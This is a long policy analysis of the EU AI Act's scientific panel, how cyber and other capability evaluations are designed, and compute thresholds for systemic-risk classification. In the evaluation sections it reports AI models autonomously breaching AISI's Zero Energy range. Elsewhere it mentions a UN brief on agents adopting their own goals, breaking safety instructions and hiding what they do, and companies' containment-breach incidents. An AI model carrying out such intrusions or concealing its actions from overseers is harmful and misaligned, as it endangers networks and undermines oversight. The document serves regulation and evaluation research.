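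5. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel. It must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and give reasons. The panel can add anything else it thinks relevant, including information it gathered itself.
6. The AI Office has two weeks to choose between acting and closing the alert. It can ask the provider for information, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. Before it does any of these, it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may also end up placing the model in the systemic-risk class, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.
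7. If the AI Office acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

An alert needs a majority of all panel members, not just of those who vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If 45 people voted, 69% of them would have to support the alert. The panel could ease this requirement by treating silence as consent in its rules of procedure.

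A more serious problem is that most voters won't have seen the provider's documents. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them, so at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from members who rely on what those three are allowed to tell them. An alert based on public evidence avoids this problem, because any member can check a published benchmark result, or rerun the test if the model is publicly available. Independent testers who publish their methods are therefore probably more useful to the panel than its right to request documents.

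The AI Office alone could take four weeks, in two two-week periods, to handle an alert that needed company documents. The provider would also need time to reply, and the panel would need time to draft and vote. Each two-week period starts only once the AI Office has a complete file, and the office can ask for more information before it decides.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any qualified alert. One could have been issued without being made public, since the duty to publish covers opinions and recommendations, with no mention of alerts. A secret alert seems unlikely, though, because a vote by 60 people about a well-known company would be hard to keep out of the press. Since August the Commission has been able to question providers without an alert, and it has done so, so the lack of one is not a sign of failure.

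### The panel's record so far

The panel made its clearest contribution after a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. Members discussed incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

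The AI Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The panel may well have influenced this request, since the topic had come up at the 9 October meeting. But the requests were the AI Office's own, and the panel's right of access covers documents that the panel itself has asked the AI Office to obtain. Any members who helped write the questions therefore have no automatic right to read the answers.

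On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person. The AI Office told members about its enforcement actions and where it wanted scientific help, and invited them to suggest topics of their own. They spent the afternoon working out the scope of their first projects, on evaluations and on four areas of risk:

- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks;
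- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

These closely match the risk lots in the AI Office's tender. It would make sense for contractors to build the tests and the panel to review them, since the panel's 60 members have other jobs and are better placed to find faults in a benchmark than to write one.

| Task in the AI Act | Known results by early December 2026 |
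|---|---|
| Alerts about systemic risks | No public record of one |
| Evaluation methods and benchmarks | Members discussed the scope of the work on 23 November |
| Advice on classifying models | None published |
| Tools and templates | None published |
| Support for enforcement in general | Questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |

A UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has worked faster in public than the European one. In September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, it published a brief on what happened. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) first blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who co-chairs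 the UN panel, also sits on the European one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the UN named its experts about four months earlier and its brief doesn't have to support an order or a fine against a particular company.

### Advisers with ties to AI companies

As with contractors, the best-qualified advisers often have ties to AI companies. Zenner argued that research grants, red-teaming contracts and policy work needn't be a problem, as long as enough panel members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial.

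The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) took nearly the opposite view. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to gain indirect influence over regulators, and that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest because it would not be able to manage them. The ICCL thought the Commission could easily find enough experts without conflicts among the academics whom it and the member states already fund. The ICCL also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the advice behind them wasn't objectively impartial, and cited D&A Pharma, a pharmaceuticals case from March 2024, as an example.

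The final rules are closer to Zenner's position. The draft said experts must have no "financial or other interests" in a provider, as quoted in ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The adopted regulation instead bars members from having a job or contract with a provider that could affect their independence during their term. It allows shareholdings, but candidates must declare any current investment in a company in the field that exceeds €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes. They must also list jobs, consultancy, research funding and public positions from the past five years, and relevant interests of close family members.

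If a candidate declares an interest, the Commission can reject them, or appoint them and keep them out of particular meetings, drafts or votes. It publishes members' declarations, so outsiders can check whether it has overlooked something.

The EU is stricter than the UN about its expert panel members working for AI companies. The UN's panel includes a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Neither could join the EU's panel without leaving their job.

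The European rule is less clear about contracts held by a member's organisation. Panel member Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, the AI Office contractor that has also done testing for OpenAI. Gleave shouldn't be the rapporteur when the panel reviews FAR.AI's tests.

Members can also have a stake in the rules. Matthias Samwald co-led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, according to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026). Samwald knows well what the chapter is supposed to achieve, but might find it harder than a newcomer to say that part of it doesn't work.

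Zenner's idea of impartiality as a group makes sense for votes, because one member with a conflict of interest can't alone pass an alert that needs 31 votes. It offers much less protection when three people write an opinion and the rest approve it with little scrutiny. The ICCL's stricter standard would suit those three, at least where the advice concerns a particular company. A specialist with ties to that company could still give evidence at a hearing, where the public would know who had taken part.

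The regulation already has a similar rule for testing. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the evaluation work could compromise any panel task the member already has, and if so give that task to someone else.

### Part-time members, non-binding advice and secret evidence

Panel members serve part-time. Most work at universities, and the others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. They promise to put in the necessary effort, but the regulation sets no minimum hours. Splitting the work into tasks for three people makes the workload manageable. The workload was also why Zenner wanted members in their 20s and 30s, pointing out that the Code of Practice owed much to vice-chairs with hands-on expertise who had put in many hours.

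The pay rules encourage members to spend their limited time on the AI Office's questions rather than their own. This matters most for alerts, the one area where the panel is supposed to raise issues the regulator hasn't asked about. The AI Office could fix this fairly cheaply by requesting regular monitoring of new models as a paid task for a few members. The panel would remain free to decide whether any problems they found justified an alert.

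The AI Office can also ignore the panel's advice. It needs this freedom because the Commission has to defend its decisions in court and must be able to reject arguments it finds weak, but it could also set aside good advice that is politically inconvenient. The ICCL had asked for deadlines and for the Commission to publish its responses to the panel's requests. It got the two-week deadlines, but the AI Office reports its decisions on requests for company information to the AI Board instead of publishing them. When the AI Office closes an alert, the regulation doesn't require it to give the panel its reasons. Publishing a short explanation each time would make a good warning harder to ignore, and the AI Office could leave out the confidential details.

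Confidentiality limits what the panel can publish. Members sign a declaration of secrecy, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The ICCL argued that this duty was enough protection and asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on access to information. The Commission kept them, so a provider's commercial interests can weigh against the panel's requests for documents and against publishing opinions based on them. Hearings partly avoid this problem because the Commission has to publish their conclusions. If a rapporteur can establish a point through a hearing or a public test, the rest of the panel and outside researchers can check it.

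## Designing an evaluation from a risk to a score

Before a contractor can hand over a test, or the scientific panel can review one, somebody has to decide what the test will consist of. There are usually seven steps:

1. describe how the harm would come about;
2. pick the point at which a model could make the difference;
3. write tasks that stand for that point;
4. find out how well people do on those tasks;
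5. choose a scoring rule;
6. fix how much effort to put into elicitation;
7. set in advance the result that would cause concern.

A mistake in the early steps is hard to make up for later. For example, careful scoring doesn't help if the tasks have little to do with the harm.

A recent British test shows how much depends on these choices. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a closed computer network built for practising attacks) so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

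### From a harm to a task

A useful description of a harm names the attacker, the target and the stages in between. For an attack on a company network, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists seven stages: scanning the target, getting in, securing a foothold, stealing login credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and reaching the objective. The designer then looks for the stage where attackers get stuck today. Free programs already scan networks, so a model that can do so adds little danger. Few people have the skill to find an unknown way through a carefully configured network, so a model that could do it cheaply would put many more companies at risk.

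Zero Energy represents this harder part of the work. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for the offices, network management and research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login to it. AISI gives the model nothing but its objective, which is to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's main administrator.

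AISI used to rely more on adapted capture-the-flag hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute began building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and barely represented defenders' monitoring. Earlier ranges still had a weak path built in for the model to find. Success on Zero Energy is more convincing because it has no such path, so a model can't get through just by being good at spotting the sort of flaw that test designers plant. The two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

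The task still covers only part of the harm. An intruder with the administrator's password hash could probably go on to steal the research or shut the company down, but the models didn't have to do either. The network is also small and runs entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins, so this result doesn't show how their networks would fare.

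### The human baseline and the price of an attack

The designer of a human baseline has to choose the right people to compare the model with. A model that outperforms novices may help them, while one that outperforms specialists could replace the scarcest members of an attacking team. A baseline can also measure effort, as in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose baseline is based on how efficiently people use their actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than this baseline on 96% of the levels.

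Time and money are natural measures for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If a professional who charges $1,000 a day needed ten days for the same job, the newer model would do it for less than 2% of the price, and an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 59 attempts. AISI switched off the model's safeguards for the test, so the $168 excludes what an attacker would spend to get a model without them. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, so an ordinary customer could not expect AISI's success rate.

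The Zero Energy result is about attacks that a model carries out alone. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would take an uplift study.

### Scoring and elicitation

Zero Energy is scored all or nothing, based on whether the model obtains the right password hash. This leaves little to argue about if a provider contests the result. But such scores can hide steady progress. If an attack has *n* steps and the model completes each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability *q*^*n*. With 32 steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step completes the attack about 3% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable completes it about 52% of the time.

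This may have happened on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. On the simple model above, that improvement requires reliability per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%. (Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can recover from mistakes.) A regulator that wants early warning should therefore also give partial credit for the steps completed. This is harder on a range like Zero Energy, which has no planned route and so no list of steps to reward.

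The designer also needs rules for runs interrupted by technical problems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. Leaving out that run is reasonable, but a tester should write down the rule for excluding runs beforehand, so that nobody can later drop an inconvenient failure and blame the equipment.

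Elicitation can change a ranking. Booz Allen, a consultancy, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of scaffolding then closed the gap. The original ranking therefore partly measured how well each model performed without that scaffolding. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that evaluators should assess a model together with its scaffolding, tools and degree of autonomy.

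A regulator could fix two levels of effort in advance. A standard level would give every model the same tools, time limit and number of attempts, so that comparisons are fair. A second level would use the best scaffolding and the largest budget that a serious attacker would plausibly have, which would give a better estimate of the danger. AISI says that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could all have improved its results. This hardly affects the findings for models that succeeded every time, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero shows only that the model failed at this level of effort.

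### The result that would cause concern

If testers choose the threshold after seeing the scores, they can always find a reason to put it just above or just below them. OpenAI had defined its "Critical" level of cyber capability beforehand. As OpenAI explains it, a model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help;
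- it devises and carries out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Zero Energy can't establish the first, because it is one simulated network. It fits the second fairly well, since the models were given only an objective and worked out their own methods. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold.

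Much depends on how "hardened" is defined, though. A second evaluator, Irregular, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI and Irregular could both be right, because they tested different targets and the word has no fixed definition. A regulator's threshold would have to specify which protections must be switched on, the number of different networks and the share of runs that must succeed.

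It should also settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that on preliminary results it could not rule out the Critical level. Under a rule that treats "can't rule out" as enough, weak testing leads to stricter treatment, so the company has a reason to test well. If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the company gains from weak testing. (The conditions for the systemic-risk class in EU law are a separate matter.)

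### Missing defenders and a badly configured router

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection software, but no security team was watching the network, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. In a well-run company, staff would have had most of a day to notice a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra and stop it. The result therefore applies more to organisations that don't monitor their networks closely.

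Such organisations exist. Red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, took deep control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two cases can't show how common this is, but they do show that a range without defenders is somewhat realistic.

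Defenders might also have narrowed the gap between the models. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, but on tasks about evading detection they scored 52% and 51%. If being caught ended the attempt, GPT-6 Astra's lead of 11 wins to none could be much smaller. Adding active defenders is probably the most useful improvement AISI could make to Zero Energy.

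The setup error is a different kind of problem because AISI did not intend it. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines that face the outside world. The test therefore shows what the models could do once they had a way to reach the inner network, not that they could have got in from outside. A test of a hardened network shouldn't depend on a mistake in a router's settings, even though real routers have such mistakes too.

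The error matters less for comparing the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was the control, and if it faced the same router, the extra access can't by itself explain why the newer models succeeded. AISI could correct the setting and rerun the test. At the median cost, another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000 in model usage.

Two smaller gaps also made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login credentials, because they didn't work well with the software that simulated the machines. The systems also lacked the latest security updates, and their patches dated from before September 2026.

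GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that it can reliably beat this network. They are much weaker evidence about how many other networks it could beat, because all 12 runs were on the same one. Three runs on each of four different networks would have given AISI a rougher estimate of reliability but a much better idea of how widely the result applies.

### Construct validity

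These are all questions of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers had to work out whether, for example, a personality questionnaire measured personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks it down into questions that a regulator can ask about any test. Do the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability? Do they resemble real conditions? Does the score predict what the model will do later? Do the results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and differ from those of tests of other abilities?

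Bean and colleagues also assessed existing benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered 21 questions about each one.

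| Feature | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compare the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, especially for terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% relied entirely on easily available material, and another 27% did so in part. This can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, questions from a maths exam that forbids calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so they won't reveal that a model makes mistakes with larger numbers.

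The review has its own limits. When two reviewers rated the same paper, they agreed only moderately (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies or governments never submitted to these conferences, including private tests of dangerous capabilities, which may be better or worse. Even so, a regulator shouldn't assume that a benchmark is valid because a good conference accepted the paper. The AI Office could require its contractors to fill in the checklist that comes with the review and explain every item they skip.

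*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the last question in statistical terms. Across models, scores on several benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, and less closely with scores for other abilities. If they don't, at least some of those benchmarks measure something else. GPT-6 Astra is a simple example. It came last in one comparison of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it broke into Zero Energy every time. Exam scores would therefore have been a poor guide to which of those models to test first for hacking.

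### How much of the law existing benchmarks cover

A benchmark can be valid but unrelated to the risks the law covers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code of Practice tells providers to consider. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that agreed best with the experts, to label the whole collection. A question could count in more than one category.

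| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
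| AI research and development | 0 |

Even the large numbers are less impressive than they look, because most of the hallucination questions are multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and any wrong answer to these counted as a hallucination.

The zeros don't mean that nobody tests for these things, because Prandi and colleagues left out confidential evaluations and some specialist ones. Their survey of what developers use lists SecureBio tests in reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, but those tests aren't among the six benchmarks. Counting questions also favours exams over simulations. Zero Energy would count as one question, though it reveals far more about hacking than the 31 in the collection. The study still establishes that reporting scores on well-known exams doesn't show that a provider has assessed systemic risks.

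*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines tests aimed at particular harms. It describes cybersecurity as a fairly mature field and tests for harmful manipulation as at an early stage. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it is external work and does not represent the Commission's position. One survey found 144 sets of safety tests, but many are very narrow, and many contain model-written questions, which can be unreliable.

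Like the Commission, Vanschoren argues that a model can be dangerous even if it is not state of the art, and therefore recommends assessing both general capability and specific harms. The expensive tests would be run only on models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. This would save a small regulator a lot of money. But a mid-sized model with unusual skill in one dangerous subject could stay below the threshold, and its provider might not present it as a tool for that field, so it would miss the expensive tests. Running a cheap screening test for each major risk on every model would catch some of these cases.

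Researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI built COMPL-AI, an early attempt to turn the AI Act into benchmarks. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) derives technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act and matches existing benchmarks to those requirements. It scores 12 models on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-4 Turbo highest overall at 0.84.

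Guldimann and colleagues say that no score, including GPT-4 Turbo's 84%, can be turned into a verdict on compliance until official standards exist. They found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse what a system does). All 12 models got full marks for protecting personal data, because the test could check for only a few pieces of information that a model might have memorised. All of them got zero for traceability, because none marked its text as machine-written.

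COMPL-AI's overall score is also an equally weighted average across principles, so good behaviour in one area can make up for failure in another. Under the law, meeting one requirement doesn't excuse breaching another. The suite also gives models credit for high scores on general knowledge and coding, under the heading of transparency, although the Act requires providers to document a model's capabilities, not to improve them. For systemic risk, higher capability is a reason for more scrutiny. The suite's cybersecurity tests check whether an attacker can manipulate the model, but not whether the model can attack others. COMPL-AI was a useful inventory of what people could and couldn't measure in 2024, but its scores would be a poor basis for a fine.

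### Leaked questions and full marks

Even a well-designed test gets worse over time. One reason is contamination, where test questions leak into training data, which Bean and colleagues think is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower version of the problem, in which everyone tries to improve on the same popular benchmark and researchers keep the training methods that happen to suit it.

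A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer be used to distinguish them or measure how much better the next one is. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the exploitation of software flaws. On a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%, according to noze. It may have seen some of the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. A regulator that knew only the 100% score would have learned that the benchmark was saturated, but little about how good the model was at attacking software it hadn't seen.

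Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025 and meant it to last longer than earlier benchmarks. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise. The exam can still distinguish between some models, but scores have risen through most of its range in 22 months.

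Cyber ranges are becoming too easy for AI models more quickly. A model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the two Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The evaluator METR described the wider problem in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks,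 models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

This makes tests more expensive and less informative. To set a baseline for a 27-hour task, a tester has to pay a skilled person for more than three working days per attempt. Once models do better than the people in the comparison, the baseline can't show how far ahead they are. Making the tasks harder doesn't keep a test useful for much longer. At METR's rate, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks in less than seven months. During the five months it took to build Zero Energy, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 2.6. METR's tasks are largely about software, so the rate for other risks could be quite different.

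### Keeping tests useful, and what it costs

The most direct remedy for contamination is to write new questions. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend that every six months the EU update how it assesses high-impact capabilities, and that a multidisciplinary group of experts oversee the choice of benchmarks. The scientific panel could serve as that group. Frequent updates make it harder to track progress, because a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. Testers can address this by running the old and new versions on the same few models, which roughly doubles the work in the months when they switch.

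Some measures take little effort. Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their files so that developers can find the files in training data and remove them. This only helps if developers look for the string. Programs can also generate many variations of a task, such as by changing the layout of a simulated network each time. But a model may learn the pattern behind the variations, so this works better against memorised answers than against training aimed at the test.

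Once models saturate a test, evaluators need harder and more realistic ones, which cost much more. If a team of five, each costing €100,000 a year, spent five months on a range like Zero Energy, the work would cost about €208,000, or roughly two-fifths of the average annual budget for a lot in the AI Office's tender. A provider's next model may beat the range within days. Tests without a single right answer, such as red-teaming by specialists, are harder to saturate, but experts have to judge the results and may disagree.

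A regulator with this kind of budget would probably do better to build one range that is easy to change than a series of new ones. Zero Energy was cheap to run once it was built. Its builders could add defenders, switch the missing protections back on and connect it to cloud services, one change at a time, and see which changes stopped the models. Companies would also learn which defences work. The AI Office's contracts run for about three years and should set aside money for such changes in every year, because a test delivered in the first year and never updated is unlikely to be of much use by the third.

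## Turning capability scores into a legal classification

Capability tests produce scores, which might be 12 successes out of 12 on a cyber range or a percentage on an exam. The AI Act requires a yes-or-no decision on whether a provider has the extra duties for models with systemic risk. So far that decision has depended mostly on how much computation went into training the model, which can be measured without testing it.

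### Two ways into the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The article names no particular benchmark. Instead, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The Commission can change this threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act. A delegated act is EU legislation that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

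A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies have to plan and reserve computing power well ahead. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should therefore estimate the total they will use before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold, so the AI Office can learn of a model before it is trained.

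The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The provider has the burden of proof, and should send benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission then considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, along with the scores and anything else that affects the model's abilities. The provider can't rely on safeguards to make its case, because in the Commission's view a well-protected model still poses risks that its provider has to keep managing. The duties apply while the Commission is deciding.

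A model below the threshold can still enter the class if the Commission designates it. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
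- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

Apart from the 10,000-user threshold, the annex sets no minimum values or weights. The Commission can therefore catch an unusual model that a formula would miss, but it has to defend each decision on its own facts. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on these criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons. Article 52 gives no similar right to a provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, without revealing trade secrets.

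The rules leave a gap because a model can belong to the class without triggering the duty to notify. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it beats every rival on every benchmark. By definition it has high-impact capabilities, so it belongs in the class. But according to the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify until a delegated act adds other criteria. The AI Office would have to spot the model itself or wait for a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

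### Estimating training compute

For a standard large language model, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the result is

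6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 20% above the threshold.

A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines use a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assume the chip achieves half of that. At that rate, the same training run would take about 6.7 million chip-hours, or 28 days on 10,000 chips. If a chip-hour cost $2, the run would cost about $13.5 million, which many companies far from the frontier could afford.

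Compute estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. Providers must count fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples they threw away, but not safety tests or failed experiments. Excluding safety tests is sensible, since otherwise a company could push its own model over the threshold by testing it more.

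### What compute is good for

A regulator can know a model's training compute before there is a model to test. The figure is easy to get, because it comes from records that the company already keeps. It is also hard to dispute, because the regulator can check the chips and hours used against cloud bills and data-centre logs. A company can lower a benchmark score just by making less effort, but it can lower its reported compute only by training less or making a false statement.

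Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe the link between training compute and performance as a solid empirical trend, though not a strict law. They add that the quality of the training data can greatly change a model's ability without changing its compute.

Their own test results show that a model trained with much less compute can score higher. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the legal presumption covers it. The presumption doesn't cover DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula above, less than a tenth as much. (DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion parameters active on each token.) Yet DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 55% of the questions in GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions,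 compared with 36% for the Llama model.

Such cases will become more common if training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", makes the problem worse. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, and a student with 30 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens in all. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24. The total is less than two-fifths of the threshold, even if training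 the teacher took 10^26 operations.

The threshold also excludes all computation after training. The three highest-ranked models in the tests by Hobbhahn and colleagues were OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour attacks on the Zero Energy range are a more extreme example. An attacker can pay for extra hours without changing the training figure.

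Regulators can therefore reasonably use compute to decide which models to examine first, but it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous, and low compute does not show that a model is safe.

### The argument over 10^25

Few people defend the present compute threshold. In 2025, France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to MLex, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated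 regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

EU lawmakers could have changed the threshold themselves in the AI Omnibus, but the official text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026, after those amendments, still sets it at 10^25.

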